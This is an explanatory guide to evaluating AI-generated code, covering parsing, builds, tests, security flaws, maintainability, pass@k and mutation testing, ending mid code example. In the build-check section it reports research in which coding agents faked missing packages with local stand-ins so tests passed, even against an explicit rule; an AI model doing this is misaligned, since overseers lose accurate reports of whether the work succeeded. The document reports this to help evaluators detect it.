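# How to evaluate AI-generated code: from valid syntax to correct, secure and maintainable software

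## What valid, correct, secure and maintainable mean for code

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes in response to a request, which may ask for one short function or describe a fault somewhere in a million-line program. Evaluators use words such as "working" and "high-quality" for several different properties, and people often mistake a claim about one property for a claim about another. The table lists eight of these properties, ordered from least to most knowledge needed to check them.

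| Property | What it means | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The text obeys the grammar of its programming language | The grammar |
| It builds | The code and the outside packages it relies on turn into a program that can run | The packages and build tools |
| It runs | The program executes on some input without crashing | An input |
| It passes given tests | Its results match the expected ones on inputs that somebody chose | Inputs with expected results |
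| It meets the specification | It does what it should on every input the specification covers | A statement of what it should do |
| It is secure | An attacker cannot use it to reach data or actions that should be off limits | An idea of what attackers try |
| It is mergeable | The people in charge of the project would accept it | The project and their judgement |
| It is maintainable | People or agents can understand, change and extend it later | Later changes, or a forecast of them |

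A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project, with a record of past changes. A patch is a set of changes to those files. A pull request is a proposal to add a patch to the project, and others can comment on it before it is accepted. A maintainer is a person who is responsible for the project and decides which patches to accept. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a chosen input and checks the result.

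An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, reading files, editing code and running commands. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, so that people can compare systems by score. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark for work on whole repositories. That score measures whether code passes tests, the fourth row of the table, and the rows below it need separate evidence.

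### One function, five versions

Suppose a web application keeps its reports as text files in one folder, and someone asks a model to write a Python function that returns the lines of a named file in that folder. Here is Version 1.

```python
from pathlib import Path

REPORTS = Path("/srv/app/reports")

def report_lines(name):
    return (REPORTS / name.read_text().splitlines()
```

The slash joins the folder to the file name, and a closing bracket should follow `name`. Without that bracket, Python's parser rejects the whole file before running it, so the other functions in the file can't run either.

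Version 2 has its brackets in order. Only the last line of the function changes:

```python
    return (REPORTS / name).read_lines()
```

The Python documentation describes methods called `read_text` and `read_bytes` for paths, but no `read_lines`. The name is a plausible invention. Python looks a method up only when it reaches the call, so this file parses, the application starts, and the first user to open a report gets an error. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* chapter draws the same line between syntax errors, which the parser catches, and exceptions, which arise as the program runs. (A type checker, a tool that compares each call with what the object offers, could flag the mistake earlier.)

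Version 3 runs, and it comes with a test.

```python
    return (REPORTS / name).read_text().split("\n")[:-1]

def test_report_lines():
    (REPORTS / "may.txt").write_text("alpha\nbeta\n")
    assert report_lines("may.txt") == ["alpha", "beta"]
```

The symbol `\n` stands for a line break. Splitting the test file at its line breaks gives "alpha", "beta" and an empty piece after the final break. `[:-1]` removes the empty piece, so the test passes. But many text files don't end with a line break, and for those `[:-1]` removes the last line of text without raising an error.

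Version 4 uses a method that adds no empty piece for a final line break:

```python
    return (REPORTS / name).read_text().splitlines()
```

This gives the right answer for `may.txt` however the file ends. But if a visitor to the website supplies the name `../../../etc/passwd`, the function returns the server's list of user accounts, because each `..` means "the folder above" and three steps up from `/srv/app/reports` is the top of the file system. Programmers call this flaw path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of security flaw, and MITRE's *CWE-22* entry illustrates it with a similar function that opens user profiles by name. An attacker can also supply a full path, such as `/etc/passwd`, because Python discards the folder when it joins a folder to a full path.

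Version 5 closes the hole.

```python
def report_lines(name):
    root = REPORTS.resolve()
    path = (root / name).resolve()
    path.relative_to(root)   # raises an error if path is outside root
    return path.read_text().splitlines()
```

The calls to `resolve` matter because, according to the Python documentation, `resolve` is the only method that removes `..` from a path, and `relative_to` only compares strings. Without `resolve`, the attacker's path still begins with `/srv/app/reports`, so the check lets it through. MITRE gives a Java example of the same mistake, in which a program checks that a path starts with `/safe_dir/` and an attacker gets past it with `/safe_dir/../important.dat`.

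Version 5 is correct, and safe against any name a visitor can type. But the project already has a helper, say `inside(folder, name)`, that performs the same check, and a dozen other functions call it. A maintainer who knows the code would probably send the patch back and ask for `inside(REPORTS, name).read_text().splitlines()`. Otherwise, if someone later finds a flaw in the check and fixes the helper, the copy in `report_lines` will keep the flaw, and nothing in the helper's file will point to that copy.

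### Which properties imply which

Each property up to passing the tests implies the ones before it. Code that passes a test must have run, and to run it must have parsed and built. This holds only for the code that the test executes, so a test suite that never calls `report_lines` will pass with Version 2 in place.

Code can pass its tests without meeting the specification, as Version 3 does. This is a false pass, a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Tests can also reject a correct solution. If the test for `report_lines` required a particular error message for a missing file, and the request had not mentioned that message, a correct function would fail. This is a false fail, caused by a test that checks for more than the specification requires.

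Early models produced valid code much more often than correct code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of empirical work, includes a study on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with unit tests. In that study, 91.5% of the generated solutions were valid code, but only 28.7% were correct and another 51.2% were partly correct.

Whether correctness includes security depends on how one writes the specification. The request was for the lines of a named file in the reports folder. It did not cover names that lead outside the folder, so Version 4 does everything requested. If the request also said "refuse all other names", the same security hole would be an ordinary bug. The international standard for software quality (ISO/IEC, 2023) suggests the wider reading, since it defines functional suitability by "stated and implied needs". In practice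 nobody writes down everything a program must not do, so it is safer to check correctness and security separately. Secure code can also be incorrect. For example, a `report_lines` that always returned an empty list would leak nothing, but it would not return the requested lines.

Mergeability is a judgement about a patch in a particular project. Version 5 would be fine in a repository that had no helper. An accepted patch usually looked correct and secure to the maintainer, but reviewers miss things. An accepted patch may also be hard to maintain, because a maintainer may take an ugly fix to end an outage and plan to replace it later. Maintainable code can also be wrong. Version 3 is wrong, but it is as short and as easy to change as Version 4.

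### Maintainability in the ISO standard

Of all these words "maintainable" is the vaguest in ordinary use, and here the standard helps most. The standard is number 25010, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Maintainability, as ISO/IEC define it, is how effectively and efficiently the people meant to look after a product can modify it. A draft of the companion standard on measurement, 25023, from ISO/IEC (2026), breaks it into five parts and offers measures for each:

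- Modularity is the capability to keep a change in one component from affecting others. One measure is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through the code, stays under a chosen limit.
- Reusability is the capability to serve in more than one system, or in building other things. One measure is the share of modules that follow the project's coding rules.
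- Analysability covers how well a person can foresee the effects of a change, diagnose a failure or find the part to modify. The measures here concern logs and diagnostic functions.
- Modifiability is the capability to undergo change without new defects or a loss of quality. One measure compares the time that changes took with the time people expected.
- Testability is the capability to support an objective and feasible test of whether the product meets a requirement. One measure is code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute.

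The draft sets no pass marks, because acceptable values depend on the kind of system. Its complexity and coverage measures can be applied as soon as a patch is written. The time that changes take is closest to the definition of maintainability, but it can't be measured until somebody has made changes. Version 5 would score well on complexity and could reach full coverage with two or three tests, but neither measure would detect the copied check.

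Some researchers use "maintainability" more narrowly. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses it mostly for fixes and small improvements after delivery, and calls the capacity to take on new features and redesign "evolvability". The ISO definition explicitly includes adaptation to new requirements, so it covers both. A study of how quickly people fix bugs in AI-written code may therefore provide little evidence of how easily they can add to it.

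Correct code can still be slow. On EffiBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, solutions by GPT-4, a 2023 model, took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written ones, according to figures collected by Kadam.

### Why a parser can be certain and a test cannot

A parser needs only the language's grammar to check whether code is syntactically valid. Python's grammar is the same whatever the code is for, whether a payroll system or a chess program. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives a definite yes or no.

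Correctness needs a specification, and a request in plain English is rarely precise enough to be one. For example, "the lines of a file" is ambiguous because Python treats up to eleven different characters or sequences of characters as line breaks, according to the blog post *Breaking up (lines) is hard to do*. Version 4 uses `splitlines`, which recognises all of them, while Version 3 splits only at `\n`. If a report contains a form feed, the old page-break character, Version 4 starts a new line there and most text editors don't. Whether that is a bug depends on what the person who asked meant by a line. Calling Version 4 correct on ordinary names assumes that they meant what `splitlines` does.

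A second obstacle would remain even with an exact specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a function meets the specification of `report_lines`. Choose any program P and any input x, and write a new function that simulates P on x, ignores the result, and then does what Version 5 does. If P stops on x, the new function returns the right lines and meets the specification. If P runs for ever, the new function never returns anything and doesn't meet it. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P stops on x. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer that question for all programs and inputs (the halting problem), so the checker cannot exist.

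Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove particular programs correct, or write in restricted languages that make proof easier. They can also use a checker that errs in a known direction. A strict type checker rejects some programs that would have run without problems. Tests err the other way, by accepting some programs that are wrong. A fair test that fails shows that a function is wrong, but passing tests show that it is right only if they cover every possible input.

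### Four questions to ask of a claim

Readers of a claim about the quality of AI-written code can ask which property it concerns, which tasks it covers, what was used to grade the code, and what the code was compared with. Kadam illustrates each question with examples from a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving such code, and from a re-run of many of those techniques under the same conditions.

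Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one their technique aimed to improve. A paper that reports more secure code therefore usually doesn't show whether the code became harder to read. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains came with no figure for correctness.

The choice of tasks could change a conclusion. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, whose problems were probably in the models' training data, almost every technique made the two strongest models' code less correct, in one case by 9.94 percentage points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the statistical uncertainty.

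The technique behind that loss gives the model warnings from a static analyser, a program that looks for bad patterns in code without running it, and asks the model to repair the code. It did very well by the analysers' counts of remaining issues, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model Kadam tried.

Kadam tested 66 techniques on a single model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with one plain attempt by the same model. Kadam then compared the techniques with best-of-n sampling, which draws several solutions and keeps the one that a ranking program scores highest. One technique beat it by more than the statistical uncertainty, about as many as chance alone would produce, and 22 did worse.

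## Checking that code parses, builds and starts

Source code goes through several stages before it becomes a running program, and a mistake that passes one stage may make the next one fail. The stages below are roughly in order of difficulty, but a package manager usually fetches outside packages before compilation because the compiler needs them to check the code that uses them.

### What each stage catches

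Parsing catches broken grammar, such as the missing bracket in Version 1 of `report_lines`, but it doesn't check what names refer to. Name resolution connects each name to a definition, so it catches a misspelled variable or a call to a function that doesn't exist. It misses a call to the wrong function if that function exists.

Type checking tests whether each operation receives the kind of value it accepts, and it would flag the invented method in Version 2. Version 3, which loses the last line of some files, would pass because the result is still a list of lines.

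In dependency resolution, a package manager (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript, Cargo for Rust) looks for the outside packages the code needs and for a set of versions that work together. Resolution fails if a package doesn't exist or if two packages need incompatible versions of a third. It can't verify that a package with the right name contains the right code.

Linking joins separately compiled pieces and system libraries into one executable file. In C++ or Rust, this step catches functions that one file declares but no file defines. Java does most of this work when the program runs, and Python has no separate linking step.

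Starting the program reveals problems in its environment, such as a missing configuration file or an unset password. It checks only the code that runs during start-up.

Syntax errors cause a small share of build failures. *PhantomRun* (2026) classified build failures in open-source projects for embedded software, which runs inside devices. Dependencies, mostly hardware-related ones, caused 71.5% of the failures, and syntax errors caused 15.6%.

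### The same mistake in Python and in Rust

Here is a Python function with a misspelled call.

```python
def export(rows, fmt):
    if fmt == "pdf":
        return write_pfd(rows)
    return write_csv(rows)
```

Python accepts the file, and the program starts and exports CSV files correctly for months. As in Version 2, the error appears only when the line runs, which here is the first time somebody asks for a PDF. The Rust and Java compilers would report that they cannot find the function and stop the build. Compilers still miss many errors. For example, a Rust program can build and then crash when it tries to read the tenth item of a nine-item list.

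A successful build is weaker evidence that code is correct in Python than in Rust or Java. Some evidence for this comes from *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which removed parts of 58 working open-source repositories in five languages and had AI systems write the missing parts. In one test, GPT-5.4 wrote whole files from a description and an outline. The reported percentages imply that all 13 Python files built, but only 5 passed every test. In C++, 24 of 47 files built, and 22 of those passed every test. In Java, 16 of 29 built, and 14 of those passed. The C++ and Java compilers had probably caught many of the kinds of fault that only the tests found in Python. However, 13 files is a small sample, and JavaScript, which has no such compiler, did slightly better than Go, which has one.

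### Build rates from snippets to repositories

Syntax is no longer a useful measure for single snippets. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found that current models write syntactically correct code "nearly 100% of the time", but that their security record had barely changed. Build rates are lower and depend heavily on what the code has to fit into. The table gives the range of build rates across the systems Yang and colleagues tested, which ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, for functions only, DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

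| What the system writes | Tasks | Builds | Builds and passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function in an existing repository | 2,324 | 50.6–85.4% | 36.7–71.7% |
| One file in an existing repository | 150 | 70.7–88.0% | 55.3–76.7% |
| A whole repository, given an outline of its files and interfaces | 58 | 60.3–62.1% | 29.3–31.0% |
| A whole repository, given only written requirements | 58 | 46.6–74.1% | 12.1–22.4% |

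The best result falls from 88.0% for a file to 74.1% for a repository written from scratch. Size is only part of the explanation, since a single function can fail more often than a whole repository. A new function must match the interfaces around it, which the model may not have seen. Functions written by GPT-5.4 alone built 63.5% of the time, and the rate rose to 85.4% when a retrieval program also showed the model related code from the repository.

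The outline had a similar effect on whole repositories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built 74.1% of them from requirements alone and 62.1% when it also had to follow an outline. In Java, the number fell from 9 of 11 to 3. The share that passed every test still rose, from 22.4% to 31.0%, presumably because the outline specified what to implement.

Readers should check which repositories a test pass rate includes. Claude Code's repositories passed 91.0% of their tests on average, but that average excludes every repository that failed to build.

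On other tasks, agents' code almost always builds. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents modernise existing repositories, 95.2% to 100% of builds succeeded, but the agents passed only 30.4% to 48.2% of the tests. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports that most failures in 446 generated repositories occurred after the code could build and load. A high build rate therefore mostly means that the remaining faults are ones a build check doesn't catch. A low build rate is more informative, because code that doesn't build can't run.

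### Constrained decoding

It is possible to guarantee valid syntax outright. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a character or a short string of characters. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the generator draws one and adds it to the text. Constrained decoding inserts a check into that loop:

1. The model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens.
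2. The generator draws one of them.
3. A program called a completion engine works out whether the text so far, plus this token, could still grow into a valid program.
4. If it could, the generator keeps the token. Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
5. The generator accepts the special token that ends the text only if the text is already a complete, valid program.

At every step, the text can still be completed into a valid program, and the loop can end only when the program is valid. If the generator runs out of time or tokens before then, the output may be invalid.

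An ordinary parser can't do step 3, because it checks finished programs. The engine has to accept any text that could be continued into a valid program.

Suppose a model is writing Version 1 again under Python's grammar, and has reached `return (REPORTS / name`. The engine allows this, since a closing bracket can still come. The model carries on with `.read_text().splitlines()` and tries to stop. The engine forbids stopping while a bracket is open, so the model adds one:

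```python
    return (REPORTS / name.read_text().splitlines())
```

The line now parses, but it crashes on every call. The bracket closes too late, so Python calls `read_text` on `name`, which is a string, not a path. The constraint made the program valid but no closer to working.

### Extending the constraint to types

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built an engine that also enforces types. They chose TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations, because most failures there were type errors. These made up 94% of compilation errors in code from the six open-weight models they tested, and syntax errors made up the other 6%.

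The engine must track which variables exist, what type each one has and what type the current position requires. In one example, a model has converted some text to a number called `num` and then written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text as its first argument. A grammar alone would allow the next characters to be `, 10)`, which is what the model CodeLlama 34B wrote when unconstrained. The type engine rejects them because `num` is a number. It then searches for operations that convert a number to text and finds `.toString()`. The model used it and completed the function correctly.

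The test used TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. When models wrote solutions from scratch, the method removed 74.8% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have removed 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of correct solutions rose much less, by an average of 3.5% of its previous value, or usually about two percentage points, because some of the code that now compiled was still wrong. For Gemma 2 27B, 9 of the 26 outputs that compiled only because of the constraint were wrong.

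Mündler and colleagues' engine did not cover all of TypeScript, so they kept any output that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the failures with it. The results are therefore a fair estimate of what the constraint does on a second attempt, but not of what it does when applied from the start.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They ran the same engine and the same six models ten times per setting, applying the constraint to every output. Unconstrained models gave correct solutions more often in all but two settings, where the difference wasn't significant. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

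Most of the damage came from valid programs that the engine could not handle. For example, TypeScript lets a function call another function defined later in the file, but the engine did not. One model had written `is`, the start of a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined a few lines later. The engine blocked the rest of the name, so the model wrote `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers. The engine would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 unconstrained solutions from Gemma 2 2B that compiled.

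Biagiola and colleagues also tried a constraint that covered the whole of TOML, a simple configuration format. This one did help, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. So a constraint helps most with weak models that make many formal mistakes, provided it doesn't forbid legitimate code. All these models are small by current standards, and models that rarely make formal mistakes have less to gain.

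### Packages that do not exist

Parsing or type-checking a file on its own doesn't show whether the packages it imports exist. A model may import a package with a plausible name that nobody has published. If an attacker then publishes malicious code under that name, the next person to follow the model's suggestion will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* by Churilov (2026) measured how often models mention packages that don't exist. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions without access to tools. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. Every model did worse on Python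 than on JavaScript. An agent that can search the package registry should do better, but Churilov did not test agents.

An earlier study of 16 models, cited in *PackMonitor* (2026), found that 19.7% of recommended packages did not exist. Most of these came from open models. Commercial models averaged 5.2%, so the best current models have improved little on the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's sample, was no longer worse than the commercial ones. *PackMonitor* uses the idea behind constrained decoding to block invented package names as the model writes them.

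The basic check is to look up the package name in a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the results agreed. He also compared creation dates to catch names that were registered only after the model had invented them.

Import names often differ from package names, so a valid import can look invented. For example, `import yaml` uses the PyYAML package. Churilov's first versions counted many such imports as invented and relied on old package lists. Correcting these mistakes lowered every model's measured rate of invented imports by about a fifth.

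The same difference in names also makes the opposite error easy. Programs import Python's image library, Pillow, as `PIL`, so someone who sees the import may try to install `pil`. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives `pil` as one example of a lookalike package. In its tests of coding models that run on a user's own machine, half the packages flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An existence check would have passed all of those, so Raj and Sahu added a classifier that uses the package's name and published details.

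Churilov found other reasons not to trust a package name just because it resolves. All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from the name of a real package. At least 23 of the suggested names had once belonged to malware that the registries have since removed. But people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, and one of those packages contained malware.

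This check is best done before the build, because a package's code can run during installation. For an unfamiliar package, a reviewer can look at who publishes it, how old it is, and whether the project's documentation uses that name in its install instructions.

### A fair build check

A build can succeed on the author's machine because of something the author installed last year. An agent's build can likewise depend on something left over from earlier in the same session. *BootstrapAgent* (2026), a paper on a system for setting up repositories, reports that agents trying to fix an error may skip a dependency, guess a version number or rely on what earlier commands left behind. The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

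1. Record the exact commit, meaning the saved state of the repository under test, and the exact commands that build and start it.
2. Start a clean container, an isolated environment that holds only an operating system and the language's standard tools. Copy in the repository and nothing from the session that produced it.
3. Install exact dependency versions from a lock file, a list that fixes the version of every package. Without one, the same code may build today and fail next month after somebody else's release.
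4. Decide beforehand who supplies the build files. If the claim is that an AI wrote a complete project, the AI must supply them, and nobody may repair them. *Zero2Repo* (2026) follows this rule: its judge neither fixes the repository nor adds missing pieces.
5. Build the whole project, including its tests. In Python, import every module as well.
6. Start the program, wait long enough for a delayed crash, and make one simple request.
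7. Put a known good version through the same steps. Yang and colleagues did this for all 2,590 of their tasks, so that they would not blame a model for a broken test environment.
8. Run the linters and report their findings separately. A linter looks for bad style and suspicious patterns, and a project can build perfectly with a hundred warnings. Adding warnings to build failures makes the build rate depend on somebody's taste in rules.

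Step 5 matters more than it may seem. In one experiment from *SetupX* (2026), a study of agents that prepare repositories for use, 90% of repositories passed a check that looked for missing imports without running anything, but only 38% passed when the container actually imported the packages. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), which cites these figures, also describes a tool that accepts a setup once the test program can find and load the tests. Loading a test doesn't run it, so Version 2 of `report_lines` would pass this check.

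Agents can also fake a dependency. Matter built small repositories whose tests needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get. Without an explicit rule against faking packages, the SetupX agent wrote its own stand-in for the package in all 16 runs, and the tests passed. With a rule in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, and it faked nothing in 16 runs. An evaluator should compare the packages in the finished environment with those the project declares, and look for new local files named after a package.

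### Cursor's browser

A public dispute in January 2026 showed what happens without the first step of that procedure. On 14 January the coding startup Cursor published a blog post about an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents worked for close to a week to write a web browser in Rust, producing over a million lines of code. The company's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

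Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors and 94 warnings. He found that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. He also pointed out that Cursor had never said outright that the browser worked, or named a version that did.

By 19 January Cursor had fixed the build and added instructions. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, followed them and got a working browser window. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) he reports that pages were legible and mostly correct, with glitches such as a large plus sign floating near Google's search button.

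Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* why the repository had been broken. Cursor had first required every commit to be correct, but a single typo could then halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor therefore decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors. Lin concludes that such a project needs a separate "green" branch, a copy that an agent regularly repairs before release. He also told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the Rust compiler had given the agents useful feedback, so embedding-shapes was probably wrong to suspect that they never compiled anything.

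Both accounts fit the facts. The public repository did not build when outsiders first tried it, but after a few days of repair it produced a browser that ran. Cursor could have prevented most of the argument by naming one commit that compiled. Even the repaired version had gaps that no build check would find. When Lin demonstrated the browser on video, JavaScript was off because one agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine.

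## Testing whether code does what was asked

A program that builds and starts may still do the wrong thing, and the usual way to find out is to run it on chosen inputs. A test pairs an input with an expected result. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it is a partial specification because it specifies the program's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. For example, the one test for `report_lines` doesn't use a file without a final line break, so it misses the bug in Version 3.

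A computer can easily generate millions of test inputs, but it is hard to determine the correct output for each one. A person can work out the correct output for a two-line file, but not for a million random files, and a program that could supply the correct outputs would already do what the tested code is supposed to do. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output.

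### Pass@k

Language models usually write different code each time they get the same request, so one attempt per problem is a noisy measure. Evaluators often draw several solutions, called samples, and run the tests on each. The standard summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes every test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it for each problem with this formula and then average over the problems:

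pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples drawn, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick k of the n samples, and the top is the number of those picks that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes 10 samples and 3 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the samples, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

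Chen and colleagues show that estimating a problem's pass@5 from its measured pass@1, as 1 − (1 − pass@1)⁵, gives a result that is too low on average. Applying this formula to a whole benchmark's score is worse. For a pass@1 of 0.30, it gives a pass@5 of 0.83. That is correct if the model solves every problem in 30% of attempts, but if it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@5 is only 0.30. Both models have the same pass@1, so the published figure isn't enough to tell them apart.

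A pass@5 of 0.92 means that someone who receives five solutions and can recognise a correct one has a 92% chance of getting a correct solution. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples, picked by an "oracle" that has seen the tests. A user who can't tell the samples apart and picks one of the five at random gets a correct solution only 30% of the time.

Codex-S, a version of OpenAI's early coding model Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem and the tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain came from having the tests. A high k is a fair measure of a system that can test its own attempts before it answers, provided its tests are as good as the benchmark's.

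### HumanEval and EvalPlus

Those figures come from HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They wrote its problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and has an average of 7.7 tests.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how many wrong solutions so few tests let through. Their system, EvalPlus, made new tests in four steps:

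1. ChatGPT read the reference solution and some of the existing tests, and proposed difficult inputs.
2. A program altered those inputs to make many more. It added one to a number, for instance, or removed an item from a list.
3. Conditions that the researchers had added to each problem, such as "n must be positive", removed inputs that the problem didn't allow.
4. EvalPlus ran the reference solution and the model's solution on each remaining input and compared the results.

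EvalPlus used step 4 to deal with the oracle problem. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval.

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but then, in its last line, converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep its items in order in Python. The items still happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's inputs, as 2, 3, 4. They come out in the wrong order on a HumanEval+ test in which both lists are 6, 8, 1.

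HumanEval+'s stronger tests lowered pass@k across 26 models, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. They also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did not beat ChatGPT on HumanEval but did on HumanEval+. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong. When Liu and colleagues kept only the most useful tests, an average of 16 per problem were nearly as effective as 764.

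HumanEval and MBPP can no longer rank the strongest models, and their problems are probably in the training data, as Kadam's results suggested. Researchers now use them mainly as material for other benchmarks and experiments. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) starts conversations from HumanEval and MBPP problems, has a user ask for one change after another, and grades the code with the EvalPlus tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to measure how the wording of a prompt affects pass@1.

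However, pass rates on the two sets of tests still differ. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions in another language, and a tool translated them into Python. The translated solutions passed HumanEval's tests 92.6% of the time and HumanEval+'s 77.4% of the time. About one in six of the solutions that passed the original tests were therefore wrong. The model would probably score higher on both sets if it wrote Python directly.

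### Coverage and mutants

The most common way to spot a weak test suite before it misses a bug is to measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It is useful for finding code that no test touches. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, had an agent write tests for 200 existing programs and told it to keep adding tests for lines its tests hadn't reached. Its tests covered 85.9% of Miller, a data-processing tool, compared with 72.2% for the developers' own tests. On the PHP interpreter, the agent's tests covered slightly less than the developers' did, 61.6% compared with 64.6%.

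Coverage counts the lines that ran, whether or not the test checked their results properly. The single test for `report_lines` covers every line of Version 3, including the bug. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as the check on file names that Version 4 lacks. Yang, Lieret and colleagues therefore added a program that flags weak checks, such as a test that looks only at whether the program exited with an error. They also ran all the tests against a dummy program and discarded any that it passed, which is easy to do with any test suite.

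Mutation testing is a stronger measure. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate bug, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if it fails at least one test, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a library charges non-members 5 euros when a book is more than 30 days late.

```python
def fee(days, member):
    if days > 30 and not member:
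        return 5
    return 0
```

The suite has two tests. One checks that `fee(40, False)` returns 5, and the other checks that `fee(10, False)` returns 0. Together they run every line, so line coverage is 100%.

| Mutant | `fee(40, False)`, expected 5 | `fee(10, False)`, expected 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | 5 | 0 | survives |
| `and` becomes `or` | 5 | 5 | killed |
| `and not member` removed | 5 | 0 | survives |
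| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 6 | 0 | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 5 | 1 | killed |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Two mutants survived because no test checks the boundary at 30 days or a member's fee. Adding tests that expect `fee(30, False)` and `fee(40, True)` to be 0 raises the score to 100%.

The score still depends on which bugs the tool plants. A tool that also changed 30 to 31 would create a new mutant that survives, because no test uses exactly 31 days. Some mutants behave just like the original on every input, so no test can kill them and a perfect score may be impossible.

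Mutation testing has a bigger limitation when the AI wrote the code under test. It measures whether the tests detect changes to the current code, which may itself be wrong. If a tool changes the `[:-1]` in Version 3 to `[:-2]`, the existing test fails and kills the mutant. The suite can kill every mutant and still miss the real bug. EvalPlus avoided most of this problem by mutating the reference solutions.

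### Generating the inputs

People who write tests, and models that write tests, tend to choose inputs they have already thought about. Property-based testing leaves the choice to a program. The tester writes down a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. Here is a rule for `report_lines`, using Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
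from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

words = st.lists(st.text("abc", min_size=1), min_size=1)

@given(words, st.booleans())
def test_lines_come_back(lines, final_break):
    text = "\n".join(lines) + ("\n" if final_break else "")
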